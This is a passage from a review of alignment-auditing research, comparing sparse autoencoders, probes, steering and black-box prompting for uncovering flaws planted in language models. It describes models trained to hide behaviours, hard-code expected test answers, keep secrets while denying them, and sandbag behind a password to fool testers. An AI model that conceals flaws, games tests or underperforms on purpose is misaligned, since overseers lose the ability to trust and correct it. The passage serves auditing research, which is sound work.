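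Prefill steering matters for the argument that top-down methods can find only what somebody has already thought of. The researchers chose the concept of confessing, but they didn't have to know what there was to confess, because the steered model's output supplied it. Honesty steering was meant to work the same way, but the steered models often produced confessions of misalignment they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

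The SAE had several handicaps. It was Goodfire's SAE for the unmodified Llama. The agent could not run it on prompts of its own choosing, whereas the steering tools worked on any message the agent wrote. The raw output was also far too long to use, so the researchers kept the 50 strongest features at each token and had Haiku discard the purely grammatical ones, along with any token whose features shared no theme. The activation oracle is a fairer comparison than the steering tools, because it read the same 50 prompts as the SAE and the agent had no control over it either. It did better than the SAE without decomposing activations, so the task did not require decomposition.

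AuditBench did not give the agent a tool for naming a concept, building a direction for it and checking whether the direction was active. The study tested top-down steering but not top-down reading, so its results don't show whether an agent that tried several hundred concepts would match or beat an SAE.

### Opposition to AI regulation

The SAE helped most with a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. In the version trained on documents, with supervised training to conceal the behaviour, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The active features included some for AI governance and for criticism of government. The agent followed these up with questions about AI policy until it could tell that the model was hostile to regulation of AI in particular.

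This case meets three of the four tests set out earlier. Nobody had told the agent what to look for, its answer matched the ground truth, and the SAE changed its conclusion. It fails the fourth test, comparison with other methods. The activation oracle led the agent to the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text continuation, which don't use the model's internals, each did so in 15. The SAE improved on conversation alone, but an auditor could have used black-box tools instead and lost nothing.

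Even the figure of 8 in 16 may overstate how well the SAE works. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration from 672 tool-model pairings, and the model was one of 12 they had used to tune their tools. They also tuned the rival tools, so the tuning probably affects the ranking less than the absolute numbers. They don't list a steering vector among the tools that found the behaviour, so the case doesn't support top-down methods either.

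By contrast, none of the white-box tools helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded sampling of user messages found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies. The white-box tools probably failed because three of them examined the model on 50 generic questions. An SAE can show only features that are active on the text it is given, and text without an Anthropic researcher in it may not activate any relevant features.

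Trained self-report later did better on this behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* applied its adapter, a set of extra weights, to a model with this behaviour and to one that fakes solutions to programming problems. Direct questioning and red-teaming had drawn no admissions from either model, but with the adapter they described their behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers. Across the whole benchmark, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. Those comparison figures probably predate the correction to the KTO models, after which the best black-box tool scored 58.0%, so it is unclear whether the adapter still leads. *WaXup* (2026) improves on this kind of training by adding models made by averaging the weights of two others, each with its own planted behaviour. Neither method is bottom-up or top-down.

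### Evidence the agent could not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools' output without an agent. In one test they put all of a tool's output into a single prompt and asked Haiku for ten guesses. In another, a stronger model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards that behaviour. Some tools that did well in these tests gave the agent little or no help, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

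In the clearest example, the agent missed a clue from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The model's planted behaviour was to "solve" impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect and presenting this as a finished program. The SAE produced a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Anyone who knows about the planted behaviour will recognise this label as a clue. The agent, which didn't know about it, asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for hard-coded answers.

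Supporters of SAEs value them for generating hypotheses, but the label in this example names only a topic, programming, and not what the model does wrong within it. The features for AI regulation also named only a topic, but the obvious next step was to ask the model for its opinion, and that was enough to reveal the behaviour. With programming, an auditor has to think of giving the model a problem that has no solution and then reading the code.

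Agents also made poor use of black-box evidence. One tool gave the agent summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that probes a model with preset scenarios, most of them about sabotage. Petri's summaries of a model that grows steadily more excitable explicitly described the escalation, but the agent misread it as sycophancy. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. They identified deference to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Overall they scored 30.9%, lower than agents that could only converse with the model.

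Agents also neglected tools that worked. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed.

The SAE's poor result is therefore partly due to Haiku 4.5, and the researchers expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. A better agent might see what a programming feature implies, but it would also ask better questions in ordinary conversation, so the SAE's uplift would not necessarily increase.

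### Secrets with most of the investigation removed

A simpler design comes closer to measuring what each tool reveals by itself. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave a small auditing model a single exchange with a secret-keeping model and the output of one tool, then asked it to guess the secret. The auditor started with information about what kind of secret to expect, so it didn't have to form a hypothesis from scratch.

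The researchers planted three kinds of secret. One model hints at a hidden word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, but refuses to decode it. The third answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. Karvonen and colleagues later tried their oracle on these same secret-keeping tests.

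An SAE has many features active at once, and the commonest are usually the least informative. Cywiński and colleagues therefore ranked each feature *f* by its average activation on the chosen tokens, times a factor that penalises features active everywhere:

$$\text{score}(f) = -\,\bar{a}_f \log d_f$$

Here ā_f is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens, and d_f is the share of all text on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature that averages 2 and is active on 1% of text scores about 9.2. One that averages 6 but is active on half of all text scores about 4.2, so the weaker but rarer feature ranks higher. The auditor then saw either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens most similar to those features.

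The table shows the auditor's scores out of 100 when someone directly asked the model for its secret. Random guessing would score about 50 on the user's gender.

| Evidence besides the exchange | Hidden word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
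| SAE feature tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Forced opening of the reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Model writes the user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Decomposition had its best result in any of these audits in the gender column, where SAE descriptions reached 87.0 and two tools that read the same layer without decomposing it reached 66.2 and 57.9. The plain similarity method sometimes returned words for both genders, which misled the auditor, but it beat both versions of the SAE on the encoded instruction. Black-box prompting beat every white-box tool on both secrets.

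The comparison includes no top-down method. Cywiński and colleagues list steering towards truthfulness among the methods they did not try. A probe would have been an even more natural comparison, since the auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender, and text from men and from women is easy to collect for training one. The SAE did better than the logit lens and similarity on that secret, but it may not do better than a probe.

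Every method in the table failed to find the hidden word when the user demanded it. When the user asked for a hint instead, the auditor scored 42.1 from the exchange alone and about 85 with either similar tokens or SAE tokens. The model has to use the word internally to give a hint, but not to refuse a demand. Reading activations shows what a model is using at that moment, which may also be why the white-box tools missed the favouritism towards Anthropic.

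As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original model, which had no hidden word. The score with SAE tokens fell to 8.9, so the successful clues did come from the secret. In an earlier draft, they had trained the hidden-word and gender models on little except the secret. This shifted the models' activations towards the secret in general, and the white-box tools did unrealistically well on the hidden word. The researchers corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat, which removed the effect. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same concern about AuditBench, because narrow training leaves traces that are easy to read. If anything, planted flaws probably make white-box tools look better than they would on flaws that arise by accident.

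### A flaw with nothing to confess

The black-box methods in these studies mostly work by getting a model to state its secret. They fail if the model never learned to describe what it is doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested people on this harder case. Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous ability from testers. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones did.

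The most important sandbagger, Cedar, was a Llama 70B model. The red team trained it to reproduce the output probabilities of a much smaller Llama unless a password appeared, so it made the kinds of mistakes a weak model would make. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The red team also gave some models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. One of the three benign models was the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing.

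In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying prompts, and classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was a sandbagger, and black-box methods had completely failed to detect it. In checks after the game, asking the sandbaggers to incriminate themselves or having them write the user's turn did not expose them either.

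The only internal method the team used blind was top-down, and on Cedar its evidence pointed to the right answer. The team had built deception probes by asking each model to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements of fact. Cedar scored high on many of the tests, and did so more consistently than any other model. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and an innocent model that sometimes switched languages scored high because the team's baseline was too narrow a sample of ordinary chat. On Oak the probe failed completely, as the team's validation had given them reason to expect. The team never trusted the probes enough to act on Cedar's scores. These human investigators showed the same gap between a tool's evidence and the final answer that Sheshadri and colleagues found in agents.

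In the second phase the team could train the models, and had time to train four of the five. They trained each on a single correct solution to a test and checked whether its performance jumped. Cedar's did, so the team changed its verdict on Cedar and finished with two of five correct. This was the most effective method in the game. It changes a model's weights without examining its internals, so it is neither a bottom-up nor a top-down method. It also raised one innocent model's score on a science test by ten points, and the team continued to suspect that model.

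The game suited probes because everyone knew the concept in advance. It tested discrimination, so the probe's success on Cedar doesn't show that top-down methods can find a flaw nobody has thought of. *Introspection Adapters* later tried its method on both sandbaggers, with the answer already known. Their answers described some kind of sandbagging 33.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for models with other flaws, but did not describe what the two models had learned to do.

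The researchers did not test SAEs blind, because training one for each model would have taken too long. They later applied Goodfire's SAE to Cedar and Oak, and remain divided on whether it would have helped. The strongest features on the tests included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have raised suspicion. But on the same tests, the strongest feature in the original Llama, which was not sandbagging, was for explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request. A blue team that saw this feature in a model under audit could easily have wrongly concluded that the model was sandbagging.

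## Controlled experiments on what the tools read

A tool that reads a model's internals can look useful only because it was compared with weak questioning. In AuditBench, for example, an SAE helped expose one model's hostility to AI regulation, but prompting in bulk exposed it more often. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They built small models in which they controlled both what a model would reveal about itself and how many of its answers an investigator could see. Under those conditions, most of the white-box tools they tried, including SAEs, gave no reliable benefit.

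### How much a tool can add

Suppose an investigator has some examples of a model's answers (D) and its explanation of them (V), and must predict its yes-or-no answer (Y) to a new question (X). A white-box tool supplies some further output (W). Zhong and colleagues prove that

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, given the new question and the information in brackets. The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X.

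The proof starts from the fact that an ideal predictor always picks the more likely answer. Its accuracy therefore depends on how far the probability of "yes" is from one half, and a tool can help only by changing that probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much, on average, a given amount of information can change it.

A gain of 5 percentage points requires I/2 to be at least 0.05², so the tool must supply at least 0.005 nats. (A nat is a unit of information, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question contains 0.693 nats.) If the investigator starts at 50%, a tool that moves the probability to 55% for either answer supplies 0.00501 nats, just above the minimum.

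However, information does not guarantee a gain. Suppose the investigator thinks "yes" is 70% likely, and the tool raises this to 85% half the time and lowers it to 55% the other half. The tool supplies about 0.055 nats, so the bound allows a gain of up to 17 points. The actual gain is zero, because "yes" is still the better guess either way.

When a truthful explanation already determines the answer, the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve on an ideal predictor. But real investigators aren't ideal, and one that reasons badly about its examples could benefit from a tool that only restates what the examples imply. An observed gain therefore doesn't prove that the tool supplied new information.

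### Models with planted rules

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions about records with ten named fields. Some copies decided whether to buy a car, others whether to watch a film or whether a request violated a policy. Each copy learned its own randomly generated decision tree, which used between one and four of the ten fields. For example, a one-field tree might approve every used car and reject every new one.

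A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give confident explanations that named only fields the rule did not use. The rest learned only to make decisions and usually gave nothing useful when asked to explain them.

The investigator saw ten randomly chosen records with the model's decision on each, plus the output of at most one tool on the same ten records. GPT-5.1 wrote its guess at the rule the model was following, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the other 90 records. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the model's decisions. The investigator got explanations by making the model's reply begin with "yes, because" or "no, because".

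| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program searches possible trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

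When the models' explanations of their own decisions were true, asking for them was the best method. When the explanations were false, asking did worse than looking at the ten decisions alone, because the investigator often adopted fields from the false explanation. Relevance patching, a refinement of the plain gradient, scored about 79% in both cases. The SAE never beat the ten decisions alone, and circuit tracing (which produces attribution graphs) beat them only when the explanations were false, by half a point.

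The program in the last row used only the ten example decisions, but it was written with the information that every rule was a small decision tree. It sampled 200,000 trees, discarded those that contradicted the examples, and predicted by a vote among the rest. With false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching, so part of the apparent benefit of looking inside the model may come from compensating for GPT-5.1's imperfect reasoning about its examples.

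Relevance patching has a clearer advantage in naming the fields the rule uses. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones. Among models trained without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4%, against 68.0% for the tree search, 63.2% for the SAE, 61.6% for the examples alone and 60.2% for circuit tracing. With four-field rules, it beat the examples alone by 22.7 points on F1 but only 3.6 on accuracy. A four-field tree has 15 splits, more than ten examples can determine, so an investigator could know the right fields and still predict badly.

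Relevance patching also helped most with the fewest examples. When explanations were absent or false, its lead in accuracy over the examples alone grew to about 10 points with three examples instead of ten.

### Why gradients helped and features did not

A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change the output. Zhong and colleagues took the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no", and calculated how sensitive this difference was to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network:

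$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial\,(\text{score}_{\text{yes}} - \text{score}_{\text{no}})}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert_2$$

Here e_t is the embedding of token t. A field's importance is the sum of its tokens' scores. Relevance patching is similar but uses different rules to carry the calculation back through the network.

Zhong and colleagues then used 80 car-buying models and the five fields with two possible values to examine why each tool rated some fields as more important than others. A tool might rate a car's condition above its colour in every model, regardless of the rule. Such ratings would reflect the tool rather than the model's decision. A useful tool would rate condition highly only in models whose rule used it. The table shows how much of the variation in each tool's ratings came from which field was rated, how much more came from the field's value, and how much more came from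 whether the rule used the field.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Used in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, strongest features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, favouring rare features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A second measure gave the same result. For each field, Zhong and colleagues calculated how often a tool rated the field higher in a model that used it than in a model that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. Both gradient methods scored above 0.79 on all ten fields, while the SAE methods averaged 0.50 to 0.51.

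The likely explanation is that a model has to represent a car's condition to read the description, whether or not condition affects its decision, so an SAE feature for condition is active in both cases. A top-down probe would presumably have the same problem, since a probe for "this car is used" should respond to used cars in every model. Gradients avoid this problem because they measure condition's effect on the answer.

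In one model that approved every used car, relevance patching ranked the car's condition first, with price a close second. The SAE features selected by gradient for the same car had labels about programming, legal standards and artistic expression.

Those labels are also a weakness of the test. Zhong and colleagues credited an SAE feature to a field only if its automatically written description mentioned the field, so bad descriptions could have hidden a usable signal. The chance-level result therefore applies to the features and their labels together. The SAEs were also made for the original Gemma, not the retrained copies. The researchers mixed general text into some of the training to keep the copies closer to the original, but the SAEs still gave no reliable benefit.

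They also asked an AI coding agent to improve the investigator. The agent tried 78 variants over about 25 hours, including some that used SAE features or attention weights. It beat relevance patching by only one or two points and found no new source of information about the rule.

### What Pando leaves open

Gradient attribution starts from an answer and traces it back to words in the prompt. It is neither bottom-up nor top-down, because it doesn't break activations into features or require anyone to collect examples of a concept. Bottom-up researchers use similar calculations to find circuits, and relevance patching was developed for that purpose. But when Zhong and colleagues used gradients to select SAE features, the benefit disappeared. The success of gradients is therefore evidence for white-box access, not for decomposition.

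Pando includes no probe or steering vector, so top-down methods remain untested on this benchmark. One variant took the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" decisions, as a top-down method would, but used it to choose SAE features. The researchers tried this variant on two scenarios, where it scored 73.6%, compared with 74.0% for the examples alone.

Pando also tests discrimination much more than hypothesis generation, which is the use of SAEs that their defenders value most. The prompt names all ten candidate fields, so the investigator has to work out which ones matter but never has to think of a concept that nobody has mentioned. Zhong and colleagues reply that their setting is otherwise easy, with short rules and known fields, and that tools that fail here are unlikely to handle a real audit. Their argument is a serious objection to using feature labels or attribution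 graphs to explain a decision, but a weaker one to using an SAE to suggest a topic worth investigating.

Caution is also warranted because the model, at 2 billion parameters, is much smaller than the models auditors care about, and because real flaws rarely depend on a value in a table. For instance, no field in the prompt corresponds to a tendency to flatter users.

The investigator also couldn't choose its ten records, whereas an ordinary auditor could change one field at a time and see whether the decision flipped. Zhong and colleagues used this method to establish which fields each model depended on, drawing 10,000 new values for each field while holding the others fixed. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so on a task like this white-box tools have an advantage only while queries are scarce.

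### Traces left by narrow training

Weak questioning can make a white-box tool look better than it is. The planted flaw can too, because narrow training may leave easily read marks in a model's activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues had worried. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such marks even when the models were processing text unrelated to the flaw.

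They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activation from the retrained model's and averaged the results:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}\left(h_j^{\text{retrained}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

They translated this average difference into related tokens, using the logit lens and a similar method called Patchscope. They also used it as a steering vector while the retrained model answered unrelated requests. When they steered a model trained on false facts about baking, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing something like a cake recipe. Patchscope's tokens for the same model included "Culinary".

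The researchers gave these results to an investigator built on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 models with four kinds of planted trait. With five further questions per model, it identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only talk to the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first investigator's detailed findings received high grades for 30% of models, compared with 1% for the second.

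This is another comparison of white-box with black-box access, and the black-box side was fairly weak, with nothing like the large batches of varied prompts that did so well in AuditBench. But the method matters to the dispute between bottom-up and top-down interpretability because it uses the same arithmetic as a top-down steering vector without needing a named concept. The researcher subtracts one model from another instead of one set of texts from another. An auditor who has the original model can therefore find something nobody had thought of without a dictionary of features.

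The method can also reveal a trait that searching the training data would miss. One of the 33 models had acquired a love of cats from training on data that contained only sequences of numbers. The investigator identified the connection to cats from the activation differences before asking the model any questions. Asking the model directly about its favourite animal might also have revealed it.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation that lay along the trace with the original model's value. If the trace is the direction (1, 0), an activation of (4, 5) in the retrained model and (1, 3) in the original combine to give (1, 5). The replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting their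 training documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as the hypothesis implies. The third had changed so much during training that almost any replacement disrupted it.

If overfitting is the cause, more varied training should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added increasing amounts of web text. One page of web text for every ten documents noticeably reduced the trace, and with equal amounts the investigator no longer did well on any model. One of the three models also learned the false facts less thoroughly. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

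These results support the worry about planted flaws, but they do not show that such flaws help every tool. Pando's models were also narrowly trained, and most white-box tools still revealed nothing useful about them.

### One flaw, many ways of training it

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mixing in unrelated data removes the problem, which would let researchers build more realistic test models fairly easily. It found that mixing in the data often made no difference.

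They trained three harmless quirks into two small base models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk. Six of these retrained a finished model on transcripts, documents or DPO preference pairs, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, "integrated" method added the quirk to the preference data that a developer would use anyway, changing less than 2.5% of it. This is closer to how a flaw might arise during normal development.

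One model might be easier for a tool to read just because its quirk appears more often. To rule this out, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared at similar rates, usually within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. They also checked whether a language model could identify the quirk from ordinary replies to unrelated prompts, and dropped the group of models where it often could.

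They then applied an activation oracle, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and a variant called the Jacobian lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. Each tool gave very different results across models that behaved alike. The ranking of training methods also varied by quirk and sometimes by base model. Integrated training was the most consistent, producing the hardest or second-hardest model for both the oracle and steering in essentially every group. Retraining with the data in a different order changed little, which suggests that the larger differences were not random.

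The quirks became much harder to find when the researchers used each trained model's replies to train a "student" from the other base model. On average, the oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. For students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs, the figure was 5.6%. One possible reason is that the original training data have an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the model, whereas a student is trained only on its teacher's normal replies.

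Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made the quirk substantially harder to identify twice, substantially easier twice, and left the result much the same four times. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing weakened the trace, but a difference in design could explain some of the disagreement. They kept the number of false documents fixed and let the strength of the planted beliefs vary, so part of the weaker trace may have come from weaker beliefs. Szablewski and colleagues held the behaviour roughly constant. They also measured differences on chat data, while the earlier study used the opening tokens of web pages.

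The oracle and the logit lens also usually did better when they could use the difference between the original and modified models than when they read the modified model alone. With the Italian-food models, the oracle's scores varied greatly by training method when it read differences, but hardly at all when it read a single model. The evidence that planted flaws inflate white-box tools' scores is therefore strongest for tools that use the original model. A developer usually has earlier versions of its own model, but the difference between an earlier version and the current one would reflect everything the model learned in between.

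Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but found so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results. They didn't test any direction built from a named concept, so we can't use the study to rank bottom-up and top-down methods. It does make existing rankings less certain, because a tool that does best on models trained one way may not do best on models trained another way. Both base models had only about a billion parameters, and a harmful flaw in a large model might behave differently.

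### Comparing outputs instead of activations

An auditor with two versions of a model can also compare the text they write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE with an ordinary language model on this task. Neither method used the internals of the models being compared. The SAE, from Goodfire, was attached to a separate Llama model that read the text.

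Both methods started with replies from two models to the same 1,000 real user prompts. In the plain method, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of replies, software grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis. The SAE method found features that were active more often on one model's replies than the other's, and Gemini then relabelled those features and turned them into hypotheses.

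A judge, again Gemini, checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues separated frequency (*f*), the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared, from accuracy (*a*), the share of those appearances in which the hypothesis named the right model. Earlier work had used something closer to a single score:

$$\text{score} = f \times (2a - 1)$$

This can give very different hypotheses the same score. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time (1 × 0.1). An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would want the first.

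The two methods had similar frequency and accuracy in all three of Kempf and colleagues' comparisons. They differed mainly in how they described their findings. When a newer version of a Gemini model used more tables, the plain method reported that it organised information in tables, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. The researchers confirmed the change by counting tables, which appeared in 13.9% of the newer model's replies, up from 0.7%. The SAE method explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation that the plain method only implied.

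In another comparison, one of the models had learned to give risky financial advice, a type of flaw Minder and colleagues had also studied. Both methods found the harmful advice, although the plain method's hypothesis about it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts. Only the plain method detected that the retrained model's replies averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method found more specific financial themes, such as a preference for aggressive growth strategies.

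In Peng and colleagues' main study, SAEs beat a prompted language model at proposing hypotheses about text. Kempf and colleagues' results suggest that a better-organised language model can close most of such a gap, at least when comparing two chatbots. Their judge, Gemini, may have favoured the plain method somewhat, since it also extracted the differences behind that method's hypotheses. The evaluation covers only the differences that a method proposed, not those that both missed.

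Kempf and colleagues do know of one such miss. The third comparison used Cywiński and colleagues' model that secretly assumes the user is a woman. Both methods detected that its replies were shorter and of lower quality, a side effect of the training, but neither detected the assumption. None of the model's replies stated it, and few of the prompts gave the model a reason to. Cywiński and colleagues' auditor had found the assumption by prompting, but it knew to ask about gender. Kempf and colleagues think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption on ordinary prompts, but they did not test this with an SAE or a probe on the model.

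## Contests over concepts named in advance

Unlike most of the studies so far, experiments by several research teams compare bottom-up and top-down methods directly. They run SAEs, probes, difference-in-means vectors and prompts on the same models and tasks. In nearly all of these experiments, the experimenter names the concept first, and SAEs have usually done worse than the other methods. Defenders of SAEs reply that the experimenters chose poor features, or that the experiments test SAEs on something they are not meant to do.

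### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well each method detects a concept and steers a model towards it. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from automatic labels for the features of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, so each concept had a matching SAE feature if the label was accurate. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept. The top-down methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The detection test included decoy texts that used a related word in another sense.

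The detection score is the chance that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it (AUROC), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*), and the researchers took the harmonic mean:

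$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of zero makes the score zero. Forcing the concept into nonsensical text therefore doesn't improve a method's score. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering strength for each method and concept, then tested it on five others.

| Method | Type | Detection | Steering |
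|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Black-box | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a few added weights) | Fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | Top-down | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Top-down | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | Bottom-up | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the 144 examples | Bottom-up | 0.917 | 0.157 |
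| Zou and colleagues' reading method | Top-down | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | Top-down | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Black-box | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means beat the SAE at both detecting concepts and steering, although its steering was far weaker than prompting. (The honesty steering that misled the agent in AuditBench used this kind of vector.) But the table doesn't show a general advantage for top-down methods. Zou and colleagues' method detected concepts about as badly as the SAE and steered worse. The linear probe was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering.

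The SAE's low detection score came mostly from its feature labels. When the researchers ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the 144 examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to difference in means. Steering did not improve, so a feature that detects a concept well may still be poor for steering.

A classifier that used only word counts, with no access to the model's internals, scored 0.914 on the detection test, so most of the concepts could be identified from the vocabulary of the texts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels favour individual words over abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the SAE's poor score. An auditor concerned with deception learns little from comparing methods on such concepts.

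### Poor data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that should favour SAEs. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a text mentions a living room. For each task, they trained a logistic regression only on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. A classifier limited to a few meaningful features might need less data and be less affected by misleading data. They compared these classifiers with five standard ones, including logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations.

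With so many tasks, SAE probes were bound to do best on some by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved this practitioner's results.

- *Plentiful, balanced data.* The practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.
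- *Scarce data.* With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, SAE probes gave no meaningful gain.
- *Unbalanced data.* The result was the same when positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
- *Wrong labels.* Here the validation labels would be wrong too, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They flipped up to half of the labels, and the SAE still had no advantage.
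- *Shifted data.* On eight tasks the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, and logistic regression usually coped better.

An SAE probe can fail on shifted data. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99), but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all.

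An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why. They had used each feature's activation on the last token only, while the Anthropic study used its highest activation anywhere in the text. When they switched to the Anthropic method, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they let the baseline probe draw on the whole text too, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe their results as "substantially more negative" than the ones they had posted a few months before.

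### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on SAEs in 2025, after investing heavily in them. They reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with ambitious goals, it should already make some useful task easier. For that task, they chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

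The training set had 4,046 prompts and four jailbreaks. The hardest test had 3,850 prompts from other sources and used two jailbreaks absent from the training set. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A linear probe scored above 0.999 on this test.

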